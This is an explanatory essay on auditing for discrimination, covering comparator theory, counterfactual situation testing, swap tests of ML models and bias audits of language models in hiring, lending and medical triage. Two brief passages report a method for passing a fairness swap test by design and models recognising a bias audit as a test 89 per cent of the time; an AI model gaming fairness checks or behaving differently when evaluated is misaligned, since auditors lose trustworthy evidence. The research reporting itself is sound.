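Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, question whether even a perception of race can be isolated. They imagine an anthropologist in a society that believes in witches. She shows people a woman who moves her lips and waves a stick, sometimes in a pointed hat and sometimes in a flat one. Viewers see a witch casting a spell when the woman wears the pointed hat, and a woman talking to herself when she wears the flat one. The movements are identical, but the hat changes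 which act the viewers perceive. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also cite psychological research in which people were more likely to interpret a push as violent if they thought the person pushing was Black.

An auditor therefore has to decide which beliefs are part of perceiving race and which are separate. Names that people associate with Black Americans, for example, also prompt beliefs about income and criminal records. An auditor who writes the same income on both applications keeps the names from prompting beliefs about income. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say the auditor's reason is usually moral, namely that people with equal incomes should get equal treatment. They ask researchers to state and defend what they think race is and what treatment they think is fair. They don't object to auditors making such moral choices, or to empirical tests of discrimination in general.

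Even so, in an experiment with randomly assigned names, the names caused the difference in callbacks. How to describe that cause remains an open question.

### Taking race apart

Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a ‘Bundle of Sticks’*, propose treating race as a bundle of elements rather than as one thing. People can change some of these elements, such as their name, neighbourhood or dialect. A researcher picks an element that matters to the question and varies only that. For example, an auditor could telephone landlords in two dialects, giving the same job and income each time, and learn how landlords respond to dialect without defining race as a whole.

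Kohler-Hausmann answers that this assumes each element of race has the same effect alone as it does in combination with the others. A dialect might put a landlord off only because of everything else it brings to mind. An auditor can check part of this by varying two elements together. With two dialects and two current addresses, there are four kinds of caller, and the auditor can see whether dialect matters only when the caller gives a certain address. But each added element doubles the number of versions, and no experiment can vary all the elements of race.

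### A narrow question

Another, plainer defence of holding everything else equal is that people want to know the answer. Pearl takes his definition of discrimination from a US employment case, *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel* (Phenomenal World, 2019). The court asked whether the employer would have done the same thing to an employee of a different race if all else had been the same. Similarly, if the bank approves men on $52,000 and refuses women on $52,000, Anna can complain without first settling how much of her salary she owes to being a woman.

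Kohler-Hausmann's objection limits what an auditor can conclude from this test, but doesn't rule the test out. The auditor can reasonably say that the bank treated applicants with the same file alike, but not that gender made no difference to Anna's chances, since gender may have affected what went into her file.

### Two kinds of comparator

Alvarez and Ruggieri (2024), in *Mutatis Mutandis*, respond to Kohler-Hausmann by distinguishing two comparators. The *ceteris paribus* ("all else being equal") comparator belongs to the other group and has nearly the same features as the complainant. The *mutatis mutandis* ("with the necessary changes made") comparator has the features the complainant would have had without the effects of the protected attribute. Anna earns $52,000, and being a woman has cost her $4,000 in salary. Her *ceteris paribus* comparator is Peter, who also earns $52,000, and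 her *mutatis mutandis* comparator is a man who earns $56,000.

Their example is a university that grants tenure purely on the number of publications. It refused both Clara and Mike, who have 12 each, so comparing her with Mike gives her no case. But Clara is a mother, and research on academic careers has found that parenthood takes more working time from women than from men. If motherhood has reduced her output by six papers, her proper comparator is Vincent, who has 18 and recently got tenure.

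The result now depends on the auditor's estimate that Clara lost six papers. Had the auditor put the loss at two, her comparator would have 14 papers, and the university might well have refused him. Comparing Clara with Vincent also makes the university answerable for something that happened largely in her home. Alvarez and Ruggieri say that Mike and Vincent each represent a different goal for the law, and that the auditor should choose between them with that difference in mind. They don't claim that Vincent is a better comparator than Mike.

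Some methods adjust only part of the record. As Phenomenal World describes this approach, the analyst traces the separate paths by which race influences the decision and allows only the influence along paths judged fair. In Anna's case, an auditor might correct her salary for unequal pay within her occupation but leave her choice of occupation alone. This avoids having to adjust everything or nothing, but someone still has to decide which paths are fair.

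### How counterfactual situation testing works

Alvarez and Ruggieri built their 2025 method, *counterfactual situation testing*, on the adjusted comparator, so the search for men starts from the woman's estimated male counterpart. To construct him, the auditor needs equations for how sex affects each feature. In their simulated bank the equations have this form, where *W* is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man:

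salary = *U*₁ − *aW*

balance = 0.3 × salary + *U*₂ − *bW*

Here *a* is the amount that being a woman takes off a salary, and *b* is a further amount that it takes off an account balance. *U*₁ and *U*₂ stand for everything else that affects a person's salary and balance, such as talent or luck. The bank doesn't record these.

In their example, a woman earns $35,000, has $7,048 in her account and has just been refused a loan. The auditor first infers her unobserved factors. Her counterpart's salary implies that *a* is $15,796 for her in the model, so *U*₁ must be $50,796. The auditor then sets *W* to 0, keeps the unobserved factors as they are and recalculates. Her salary becomes $50,796 and her balance rises to $13,852. About $4,700 of the increase in her balance comes from the higher salary and the rest from removing *b*.

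The software then finds the women closest to her real figures and the men closest to $50,796 and $13,852, and compares the two groups' refusal rates as in the ordinary method. The groups are meant to differ in salary and savings, because Alvarez and Ruggieri regard that difference as part of the disadvantage she has faced as a woman.

This woman would have no case, because the simulated bank would also refuse her counterpart and men like him. It approves anyone whose salary plus five times the balance exceeds $225,000, and her total is $70,240 while his is $120,056. The method detects discrimination against women nearer the cut-off. For example, a woman who earns $90,000 and has $25,000 in her account has a total of $215,000, so the bank refuses her. In the simulation, *a* averages $15,000 and *b* averages $1,200. With those amounts restored, her counterpart earns $105,000 and has $30,700,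 so his total is $258,500 and the bank approves him.

*Counterfactual fairness*, which Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, compares each person's decision only with this counterpart's, not with those of neighbours. The bank's model passes this test for the woman on $35,000 but fails it for the woman on $90,000. Alvarez and Ruggieri add the neighbours partly because courts often ask for a measure of uncertainty.

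### What it found

Alvarez and Ruggieri tried the methods on 5,000 simulated loan applicants, 1,712 of them women, and on records of 21,790 real applicants to US law schools. The law-school decisions were not real. The researchers invented a rule that combined grades and test scores, set the bar using the entry standards of a top school, and so admitted only 2.3 per cent. These are the numbers of people flagged with 15 neighbours on each side, counting any gap above zero:

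| Complainants | Ordinary situation testing | Counterfactual situation testing | Counterpart gets a better decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, simulated loans | 55 (3.2%) | 288 (16.8%) | 376 (22.0%) |
| Non-white applicants, law school | 33 (0.9%) | 256 (7.3%) | 231 (6.6%) |
| Women, law school | 77 (0.8%) | 78 (0.8%) | 56 (0.6%) |

Most of the loan cases remain after allowing for the margin of error: 272 of the 288 under the counterfactual method, and 44 of the 55 under the ordinary one. With 250 neighbours, the counts rise to 534 and 204. For women applying to law school, the two methods hardly differ, probably because the causal model adjusts their grades and scores only slightly. When the researchers counted only significant cases, the ordinary method found 57 and the counterfactual method found 43.

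A higher count doesn't mean a method is more accurate, since nobody knows how many of these people suffered discrimination. In the loan simulation, the researchers wrote the penalty for women into the data, then gave the method the equations they had used. The result shows that the method can recover a disadvantage when its causal model is right.

The simulated bank never sees an applicant's sex, so it can't treat a man and a woman with identical figures differently. The gaps in the 55 cases from the ordinary method arise because the neighbours are not quite identical. In these cases the women's neighbours average about $224,800 on the bank's formula and the men's about $227,900, on either side of the $225,000 cut-off.

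Alvarez and Ruggieri also report cases of discrimination where the model is counterfactually fair. They explain that this could happen when the bank refuses both a woman and her male counterpart. If he falls just short of the cut-off, the bank will have approved some men with similar profiles, and a gap appears that comparing only the two of them misses.

The extra cases they actually found were women who got their loans but were close to being refused. For this test they counted the woman and her counterpart among the neighbours, which raised the number of loan cases to 420, 44 more than the 376 in which the counterpart got a better decision. In those 44, the bank approved every man in the comparison, including the counterpart, so it must have approved the women too, or they would have failed the test of counterfactual fairness. On average it had refused about a third of the women most like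 them. It is a stretch to call these 44 women victims of individual discrimination, and fairer to say that the bank's rule put women like them at risk.

The neighbours can also weaken a finding. In one case the bank refused a woman but would have approved her male counterpart, which breaches counterfactual fairness. But it had also refused all 15 of the real men most like him. His was the only approval in the group, and the gap of 6 percentage points was well within the margin of error.

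### What the verdict depends on

The woman in the earlier example has a salary of $90,000 and a balance of $25,000. If an auditor thinks that being a woman has lowered her salary by $3,000 and affected her balance only through her salary, her male counterpart will have a salary of $93,000 and a balance of $25,900. His total is $222,500, so the bank refuses him too, and this time its decision passes the counterfactual fairness test.

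The bank's file isn't enough to determine which auditor is right. Suppose women in the file earn $15,000 less than men on average. Employers may have paid them less for the same work, or the bank may have a branch beside a nursing college, so that its female customers tend to be younger. Either explanation could account for the gap, but only the first justifies adding $15,000 to a woman's salary. The method also assumes that no unrecorded factor affects two of the variables at once, which Alvarez and Ruggieri concede is difficult to test.

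They think the people involved in a dispute should agree on the causal model, and say that whether it is the ground truth is then secondary. That could work for a regulator and an industry that negotiate a standard in advance. In a lawsuit, the two sides have an incentive to disagree, and each can hire an expert to draw its own causal diagram. Agreement also wouldn't satisfy Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, because a model that adjusts salary still treats sex as a separate variable with arrows leading out of it.

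The method can also count a bank's use of an applicant's real income as discrimination. The woman who earns $35,000 has to repay her loan from that income, whatever she would have earned as a man. A bank that lent to her as though she earned $50,796 might lose its money and leave her with a debt she couldn't pay. Alvarez and Ruggieri accept that looking for discrimination in data already known to be biased can sound like a "self-fulfilling prophecy". They designed the method for *indirect discrimination* in European law, where a neutral-looking practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage. A finding there is only the start of a case, and they accept that the bank could still justify its use of income in court.

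In US terms, the adjusted comparator is therefore closer to disparate impact than to disparate treatment. Peter is the better comparator for testing whether a loan officer marked Anna down for being a woman. The man on $56,000 helps to show whether the bank's rules pass on a disadvantage that began elsewhere.

### Two attributes at once

A Black woman may suspect that a bank treats her worse than it treats both white women and Black men. Alvarez and Ruggieri distinguish two ways to test this. *Multiple discrimination* means she fares worse in two separate tests, one for race and one for gender. *Intersectional discrimination* means she fares worse in a single test that compares Black women with everybody else. Alvarez and Ruggieri report that European law recognises only multiple discrimination.

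The choice can determine whether an audit detects a disparity. Suppose a bank refuses half of its qualified Black women and 20 per cent of all other qualified applicants, and the auditor uses 40 neighbours on each side. In the race test, the protected neighbours are Black men and Black women in equal numbers, so their refusal rate is 35 per cent, against 20 per cent for white applicants. The gender test gives the same 15-point gap. Because there are two tests, each must meet a stricter standard, with a margin of about 19 points, so neither detects the disparity. The single test does, because it compares 50 per cent with 20, and the 30-point gap exceeds its margin of 17.

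In the law-school data, about 1,830 applicants were non-white women. With 15 neighbours, the counterfactual method found 8 cases of multiple discrimination, all of which were also among the 130 cases of intersectional discrimination it found. Alvarez and Ruggieri take this as support for legal scholars who want the law to recognise intersectional discrimination.

Their own breakdown suggests a narrower conclusion. In the 122 cases that only the single test found, average refusal rates differed little in the gender test (96 and 94 per cent) but greatly in the race test (93 and 23 per cent). Many of these women would probably have succeeded with a claim based on race alone. The figures are a good argument against making a complainant prove both kinds of discrimination separately, but weaker evidence of a disadvantage that appears only when race and gender combine.

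Pairs are also harder to find when an audit combines two attributes. A non-white woman's counterpart in "everybody else" could be a white man, a white woman or a non-white man. The auditor has to pick one or blend them, and each choice may give a different gap. The protected group is also smaller. Non-white women made up 8.4 per cent of the law-school file. A bank file of 1,000 people with the same mix would include 84 non-white women, so a search for one woman's 64 nearest protected neighbours would take in about three-quarters of the group.

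## What happens when the attribute is swapped in a model's input?

An auditor can submit Anna's application to a model twice, changing only her gender, because the first submission doesn't affect how the model handles the second. A loan officer might remember the first one. If the model always gives the same answer to the same input, any difference between its two answers must come from the changed entry. The auditor doesn't have to find a comparable man like Peter, or estimate what Anna would have earned as a man.

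In *Fairness Testing*, Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017) use this test to define discrimination. Software is fair with respect to race if changing the applicant's race never changes the output, whatever the other inputs are. They measure how much software discriminates by the share of possible applicants for whom the change alters the output, such as 13 per cent. The auditor doesn't need to know whether Anna deserved the loan, because the test only compares the model's two answers with each other. The test also catches discrimination that cancels out in the approval rates, such as when a model refuses one Black applicant because of race and approves another for the same reason.

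### Models that never receive the attribute

If the bank leaves race out of its model's input, swapping an applicant's race cannot change the decision. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply, and the model refuses everyone from the city's northern postcodes. If 80 of the Black applicants but only 10 of the white applicants live there, the model will refuse eight times as many Black applicants as white ones. It will still pass all 200 swaps, even if somebody chose the postcode rule to keep Black applicants out.

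Besse, del Barrio and colleagues (2020), in *A survey of bias in Machine Learning*, demonstrated the problem on the Adult data, which describe about 48,000 people from a 1994 US census. They trained four kinds of model to predict who earned more than $50,000, as a stand-in for loan decisions. In the records, women were 36 per cent as likely as men to earn that much, and the ratio was even lower in the predictions of all four kinds of model. A yes-or-no prediction can easily widen such a gap. If 40 per cent of people in a job earn over $50,000, the prediction most likely to be right for each of them is that they don't.

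The researchers then removed sex from the data and retrained three of the models. Swap tests found no discrimination, but accuracy and the ratio between women and men hardly changed, probably because the models could infer sex from the other columns.

Besse and colleagues also describe a way to pass the test on purpose. They run each applicant through a model that uses sex, once as a woman and once as a man, and give the applicant the better decision, so swapping the applicant's sex can't change the outcome. In their trial, this had little effect on the ratio of women's to men's rates of favorable decisions.

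Once sex was removed from their inputs, the models couldn't treat a woman worse than a man with the same record, so these results don't show that they did. A swap test that leaves the output unchanged is good evidence that a model doesn't use the attribute directly, but it doesn't measure disparate impact. To look for that, Besse and colleagues recommend also changing the features that depend on sex, which means constructing a counterfactual counterpart again, with all the assumptions that requires.

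### Searching for discriminatory pairs

If a model does receive the attribute, the auditor has to decide which cases to swap. Themis, a program by Galhotra and colleagues, chooses them at random. The auditor lists the values each input can take, and Themis generates applications from those values, swaps the attribute in each and counts how often the decision changes. If the true rate is 13 per cent, a thousand random applications will usually give an estimate within about 2 percentage points of it.

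Themis can also test several attributes at once. Changing race and age in every combination includes changing race alone, so the rate for the two together can't be lower than the rate for race. If the rate for race already exceeds the auditor's limit, Themis can skip the combinations that include race. Of the 20 programs the researchers tested, 12 came from work on avoiding discrimination. Even in some of these, decisions depended on the tested attribute for up to 98 per cent of the inputs in one part of the range.

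Random sampling works poorly when discriminatory pairs are rare. If the swap changes the decision for one application in 10,000, a thousand random tests have about a 90 per cent chance of finding nothing. Later tools therefore search for such pairs. According to *MAFT* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), Aequitas first looks across the whole range of inputs for some cases where the swap changes the decision, then makes small changes to those cases to find more.

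A search can go faster if it moves towards applicants near the model's cut-off. Suppose the bank's model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1 and approves anyone above 0.5. Changing "female" to "male" might raise the score by only 0.02, which would change the decision for an applicant at 0.49 but not for one at 0.30. So it helps to know which changes in income or debt will move an applicant towards the cut-off. In a neural network, the *gradient* gives this information by listing how steeply the score rises or falls with each feature. Two earlier tools, ADF and EIDIG, calculate the gradient from the network's internal workings, which a bank may not let an outside auditor examine.

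MAFT, the tool that Wang and colleagues built, estimates the gradient from the outside. Write *f*(*x*) for the score of applicant *x*, and *h* for a small change to feature *i* alone. The slope for that feature is approximately

[*f*(*x* with feature *i* raised by *h*) − *f*(*x*)] / *h*.

If raising Anna's income by $100 moves her score from 0.4600 to 0.4604, the slope is 0.000004 per dollar. With ten features, the auditor needs eleven scores, one for the original application and one for each altered copy. The estimated slopes are slightly off, but the search mostly depends on whether each one is positive or negative. MAFT found about as many discriminatory pairs as EIDIG, and nearly 15 times as many as Aequitas. MAFT requires the score, so an auditor who receives only "approve" or "refuse" can't use it.

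### Pairs that could not exist

These searches may change any feature to any permitted value, so they often produce unrealistic cases. *Latent Imitator* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a loan to a 10-year-old. If the model approves the loan for a boy and refuses it for an otherwise identical girl, no customer is worse off. The model was trained on adults' records, so its predictions for children are close to arbitrary, and swapping the gender can change them in either direction.

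Xiao and colleagues start from realistic records instead. Like FlipTest, their method uses a generative adversarial network, but here the network turns a list of random numbers into an invented applicant who resembles the people in the data. The software generates a million of these, runs them through the model under test, and finds a flat boundary that roughly separates the lists that lead to approval from those that lead to refusal. It then moves each list straight to this boundary. If *z* is the list, **w** the direction at right angles to the boundary and *b* a constant, the new list is

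*z*₀ = *z* − (**w** · *z* + *b*) **w**,

where **w** has length 1. Because the real boundary is seldom flat, the software also tries a point a short distance to either side. It turns all three lists back into applicants, swaps the protected attribute and keeps the first applicant whose decision changes.

On the Adult data, with a neural network and a one-hour limit, this method found 86,065 cases in which changing sex changed the prediction, while Aequitas found 3,484. The people it invented were also more like the real ones, on a measure comparing the spread of each column and the correlations between pairs of columns. Retraining models on the cases the method found reduced the share of predictions that a swap could change by 46 per cent on average among random inputs, and by 33 per cent among the original records.

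But they measured the realism of the invented applicant, not of the swapped version. If a plausible record lists a woman's relationship to the head of the household as "wife", changing only her sex makes the record odd. Swaps are safest when every other entry would be unremarkable for either sex.

Galhotra and colleagues make the opposite point, that restricting tests to realistic inputs can hide discrimination. Both points are valid, but for different purposes. If changing race changes the model's answer for any input, even an unrealistic one, the model uses race, and a programmer will want to know. To estimate how many customers this affects, the auditor has to swap the attribute in applications like those the bank receives. The 86,065 cases can't be used for that estimate because the software was searching for such cases.

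### Names in place of an entry

A language model takes text as input, which may have no separate field for race. Auditors usually change the name on the document instead, as Bertrand and Mullainathan did with their résumés. The name only signals the attribute, so the test depends on the model associating it with the intended group.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) modelled their test in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* on a field experiment by the economists Kline, Rose and Walters, who sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, applicants with distinctively White names heard back 1.6 percentage points more often than those with distinctively Black names. Gao and colleagues took 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and made four pairs of applicants for each, 24,024 pairs in all. The applicants in each pair had the same education and work history but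 different names. The researchers asked each of 14 language models to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to each applicant separately.

The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 points. It gave different answers within 1,396 pairs, choosing the White name in 953 and the Black name in 443. None of the 13 models released in 2024 or later significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by between 0.4 and 3.0 points, and the other four showed no clear gap. The results for sex were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve newer models tested favoured women, in one case by 5.8 points.

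Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models and suggest that developers' later training caused it. The evidence that newer models don't share the traditional bias is strong, since it covers models from eight companies, but the evidence about the older generation comes from only one model. The researchers also didn't compare versions of a model with and without the later training.

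The average gaps also understate how often changing the name changed the answer. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, had the largest racial gap, at 3 points, but gave different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15 per cent. The gap implies that roughly 2,180 of those pairs favoured the Black name and 1,460 the White one, so most of the changes cancelled out. They may have come from particular names, or from small instabilities in the model's answers, rather than from race.

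### Pain relief

US doctors give Black and Hispanic patients less pain treatment than White patients, a well-documented bias. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) gave language models medical cases in which they varied the patient among four races and two sexes. They compared every version with a White man who had the same symptoms. Some prompts stated the patient's race and sex, and others gave only a name. The main study covered 17 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen. The researchers ran some models at more than one setting, for a total of 24 configurations.

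They made 1,386 comparisons. Some would look significant by chance, so they applied a correction that requires stronger evidence for each, and none remained significant. Six were significant under a weaker correction that counted only the comparisons within one configuration and type of prompt, and all six favoured Black patients. For example, one DeepSeek configuration offered opioids to Black men about 10 percentage points more often than to White men. On the 50 cases that a clinician had written, no difference in estimated pain exceeded 0.17 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

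The evidence on opioids is weaker. In a smaller study of six cases, the researchers couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in how often the models recommended strong opioids. In the larger study, 9 of 17 configurations offered the White man an opioid at least 95 per cent of the time, so they could hardly have offered one to anyone else more often.

Swapping an attribute can show bias only if the other facts in the prompt leave the decision open. In a trial run, the prompts included the patient's own rating, such as 9 out of 10. Two of the four models repeated that number every time, whoever the patient was, so the researchers removed it.

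Recommendations differed much more between models than between any of the patients. For the same White man, one configuration recommended the higher dose in 6 per cent of its answers and another in 93 per cent. Some of this gap may reflect differences in how the researchers ran the models.

### One group, several cues

The smaller pain study also shows why one name per group isn't enough. Each group had two names. Google's gemma3 rated the White men's pain slightly lower than the other patients', but nearly all of the difference came from one name, Greg Baker. The other patients' ratings averaged 0.133 points higher than his, but only 0.010 points higher than Todd Walsh's. An auditor who had used only Greg Baker might have reported a small bias against White men.

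Using more names helps with this problem, but it doesn't remove other associations that a group's names share, such as class or being foreign. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a set of test cases for hiring, lending and medical triage, warns that its Hispanic names don't isolate race.

An auditor could instead state the person's race, or write the request in a dialect. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, tested whether it matters which. They used 14.8 million prompts in which a user asks for advice about symptoms, a starting salary or a legal problem, and the right answer doesn't depend on race or sex. They gave three models four kinds of cue:

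- a first name, such as Tyrone, in a note about the user
- a note that states the user's race or sex
- an earlier conversation with a person from the group
- for race, a translation of the request into African American Vernacular English.

For each prompt, the researchers measured how far a cue moved the model's answer from the one it gave without a cue. They correlated these changes between pairs of cues to see whether two cues moved the same answers in the same direction. A correlation of 1 means the two patterns of change match perfectly, apart from their size and average level, and 0 means they are unrelated.

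| Cues compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Names from different lists, same race | 0.99 |
| Earlier conversations from different collections, same race | 0.92 |
| Names and stated race | 0.84 |
| Earlier conversations and other cues | 0.70 |
| Dialect and other cues | 0.49 |
| Black and White users, same kind of cue | 0.98 |
| Users of the same race, different kinds of cue | 0.66 |

In the last two rows, replacing a Black name with a White one barely changed the pattern of answers, but replacing it with another sign that the user was Black changed it a good deal. This may be partly because any note about the user affects the answers, whatever its content.

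A correlation can also miss a constant gap. If a model advised every Black user to ask for $2,000 less than the matching White user, the correlation would still be 1. Tonneau and colleagues therefore also compared average outcomes. These mostly differed little between Black and White users when race was signalled by names or earlier conversations, but often differed when it was signalled by dialect or stated directly. On legal questions to GPT-5.2, Black users appeared to get more favourable answers than White users with some cues and less favourable answers with others.

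The researchers trace these conflicts to two causes. Some cues signal the group to the model more strongly than others, and each cue brings other features of language with it. Dialect is the extreme case of the second cause, because translating a question into dialect changes its wording. If the answer changes, the model may be responding to race, or to grammar that is rarer in its training data. A user who gets worse advice can object either way, but a developer would need to know the cause. An auditor who finds that changing names makes no difference can report that result, but can't conclude from it that the model treats Black users equally.

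### Rating one at a time or ranking side by side

The form of the question may also cause audits to conflict. In a 2026 study of charitable aid, Lukk found that models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time, but marked some minority groups down when ranking requests side by side. If this pattern is general, two auditors could test the same model and report opposite biases.

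Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, took 12 applicants each for hiring, lending and triage from *AgentFairBench* and gave each one 40 names, five for every combination of four races and two sexes. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rated applicants from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions about them and ranked them in groups of four. The study took 40,726 requests.

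None of the 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the reversal didn't appear. Black applicants still got slightly higher ratings than White applicants, by 0.047 points, about half the gap in Lukk's study. The rankings showed no clear difference.

This result can rule out only gaps large enough for the test to detect. To find out how large that is, the researchers added artificial gaps to the triage rankings. They measured a gap of 0.50 standard deviations as 0.48 and a gap of 0.10 as 0.08, but the margin of error for the smaller gap included zero. With extra data for hiring, they could rule out a ranking penalty as large as Lukk's, but they couldn't do so for lending or triage. They also let the models give tied ranks, which Lukk's study did not, so they can't say whether the reversal would return if a model were forced to choose.

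The models ranked all four applicants equally every time when their applications were otherwise identical, whether they differed in the race suggested by the name or only in a hobby. The ties between applicants of different suggested races could be a sign of fairness, or the models may have ranked them equally only because the test was obvious. When the researchers asked what the request was for, the models' answers described it as a fairness or bias test 89 per cent of the time, but did so just as often when only the hobby differed. Identical applications and an obvious test always occurred together, so the study can't separate the two explanations.

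Vohra and Ravikiran had to disguise the test to get any ranking at all. They put four applications of different quality in each prompt and arranged the names so that, over the whole set of prompts, every race appeared equally often at each level of quality and in each place on the list. The matched pairs exist only across prompts, where the auditor can compare how the same application fared under different names. When asked openly about the purpose of these prompts, the models mentioned fairness only 2 per cent of the time.

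This balance can easily fail, as it did in one of the researchers' own checks. They reworded the instructions for a subset of the hiring cases in which the Black names happened to be on weaker applications, and Black applicants seemed to fall 0.32 points behind. The gap shrank to 0.01 when the researchers compared the same applications under both sets of names.

### Who comes first on the list

The largest effect in the study came from applicants' position in the list rather than their race or sex. Applicants at the top gained 0.11 places, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect on the rankings was 0.049 standard deviations. The margins of error are too wide to be sure that position mattered more. Young and Matthews summarise this finding as a difference between rating and ranking, but it concerns only the order of the list.

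The order in which candidates are listed matters more when a model has to pick one. In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) gave six models 697 pairs of candidates with identical qualifications, in fields from hiring to criminal justice. For 255 of the pairs, the researchers told the models to select one candidate. The main run always listed the candidate from the more privileged group first, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 appeared to prefer that candidate. Reversing the order showed that all six models favoured whichever candidate came first in these forced choices.

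Running both orders lets an auditor separate a model's preference for a candidate from its preference for a position. Suppose Anna and Peter have identical applications, and a model picks Peter 80 times in 100 when his comes first and 30 times in 100 when it comes second. On average it picks him 55 times, so it leans towards Peter by 5 points and towards the first applicant by 25. An audit that always put Peter first would have reported 80 to 20. When Bhargava and colleagues averaged over both orders in their hiring cases, all six models leaned towards the candidate from the less privileged group. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, that lean was 0.11 on a scale where 1 means always choosing the same kind of candidate, while its preference for the candidate listed first was 0.80.

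Most of the pairs differ in more than one attribute, so they can't show which one mattered. A typical pair compares a White man with a Black working-class woman, and only 25 of the 150 hiring pairs differ in race alone. The researchers chose such combinations because they reflect documented disadvantages, and claim to measure only which candidate a model favours.

They also asked, for every pair, both who was likely to succeed and who should succeed. In one hiring case, Claude Opus 4.6 predicted that the privileged candidate would get the interview, citing known discrimination, but chose the other candidate when asked to decide. An auditor who used the first question to test for bias would have mistaken the model's prediction for a preference for the privileged candidate.

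### Auditing a system that ranks applicants

Many employers use software that ranks résumés by how closely they match a job description. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that audits such systems automatically, built by a team mostly from the staffing company ManpowerGroup. A language model writes a résumé without personal details, then rewrites it for applicants who differ in sex, age, place of residence, languages and disability. The tool compares the rankings on nine measures and labels each result "pass", "investigate" or "fail".

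A test of this method used an invented example with five jobs and 100 candidates, each in a neutral version and nine variants. Of 90 results, 86 passed and 4 needed investigation. At least one of those four concerned the neutral version, so that one can't have been a sign of discrimination.

Those passes are weaker evidence than they look. According to the paper, each variant changes one characteristic at a time, but every variant in the example changes at least two. The first variant turns a young man who lives nearby and speaks French into an older woman who lives further away and also speaks English. If the system marked her down for her age and up for her English, the two effects could cancel. An employer may also have good reason to care about languages.

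A more serious gap is that the tool ranks each variant only against other résumés of the same variant. Suppose the system took 0.015 off every woman's score. Each woman would keep her place among the women, so all eight measures that depend on rank would stay the same. The ninth measure is the average change in score, and 0.015 is within the tool's tolerance of 0.02. In a real list that included men, the same deduction could move a woman down many places if the scores were close together. The auditor could detect this by putting one woman's résumé into the men's list and checking its rank.

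Yashwant and colleagues recognise that a language model might alter a candidate's qualifications while rewriting the résumé. They check for this by measuring how much the rewriting changes the résumé's score for the job. But the tool uses the same change in score to measure bias, so a lower score could mean either that the new résumé is worse or that the system has penalised the person it describes. Someone has to read the two résumés side by side to find out which.

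## When does a gap mean discrimination rather than chance or a missing fact?

If the bank refuses Anna and approves Peter, the reason may be chance or a fact the auditor never recorded, rather than her sex. Another possible explanation, less obvious and raised by economists, is that hidden qualities vary more in one group than in the other. An auditor can test for all of these, though some of the tests are weaker than they look.

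### Pairs from the same group

An auditor can measure chance with *placebo pairs*, each made of two similar people from the same group, such as two men with Anna's finances. The protected attribute can't explain a difference within such a pair. If the bank often approves one man and refuses the other, a single pair in which a woman and a man get different decisions is weak evidence of discrimination.

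The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) used placebo pairs in a housing study that began in 2000. According to HUD's *Discrimination in Metropolitan Housing Markets*, three testers instead of two asked about each advertised home, in 70 tests in Baltimore and 70 in Miami. In half the tests a minority tester went first and two white testers followed. In the other half a white tester went first and two minority testers followed. These are some of the results for Black and white testers, as percentages of tests:

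| Treatment | White tester favoured | Black tester favoured | Total | Two testers of the same race treated differently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rental: home available | 9.9 | 5.6 | 15.5 | 15.5 |
| Rental: asked to fill out an application | 9.8 | 29.6 | 39.4 | 9.9 |
| Sale: offered financial assistance | 32.9 | 17.1 | 50.0 | 27.1 |
| Sale: follow-up phone call | 24.3 | 15.7 | 40.0 | 32.9 |

Subtracting the placebo rate from the cross-group rate leaves nothing in the first row, so chance alone could explain those differences. It leaves 29.5 points in the second row, where agents mostly favoured the Black tester, and 22.9 in the third.

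The last column counts differences in both directions, so it should be compared with the total. HUD instead compared it with the share of tests that favoured the Black tester, and was puzzled that 15.5 per cent was so much higher than 5.6 per cent. It suggested that agents may be more careful to act consistently when customers of different races visit close together. Comparing the last column with the total removes the discrepancy HUD was trying to explain. The samples were also small, as each figure seems to come from about 70 tests, which makes 15.5 per cent only 11 of them.

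### Why subtraction isn't enough

Suppose a bank decides borderline applications partly by chance, and approves men like Peter 60 per cent of the time and women like Anna 40 per cent of the time. In pairs of a man and a woman, it approves only the man in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 per cent of cases and only the woman in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 per cent, so 52 per cent of the pairs are discordant. In pairs of two men or two women, 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48 per cent are discordant. Subtracting this placebo rate from 52 per cent leaves 4 points, although a woman's chance of approval is 20 points lower than a man's.

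Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, give the general rule for yes-or-no decisions. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two groups' chances of approval on the same case, then

cross-group rate = average of the two placebo rates + (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

Because the last term is squared, a 10-point difference in the chance of approval adds only 1 point to the share of discordant pairs. A cross-group rate close to the placebo rate is therefore poor evidence that the bank is fair.

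The direction of the differences is more informative. In the example, 36 per cent of pairs favour the man and 16 per cent favour the woman, a gap of 20 points. If sex made no difference, each pair with different outcomes would be equally likely to favour either person. Among 100 pairs, a split of 36 to 16 or worse against the women would then happen less than 1 per cent of the time. This is a sign test, and it doesn't need placebo pairs.

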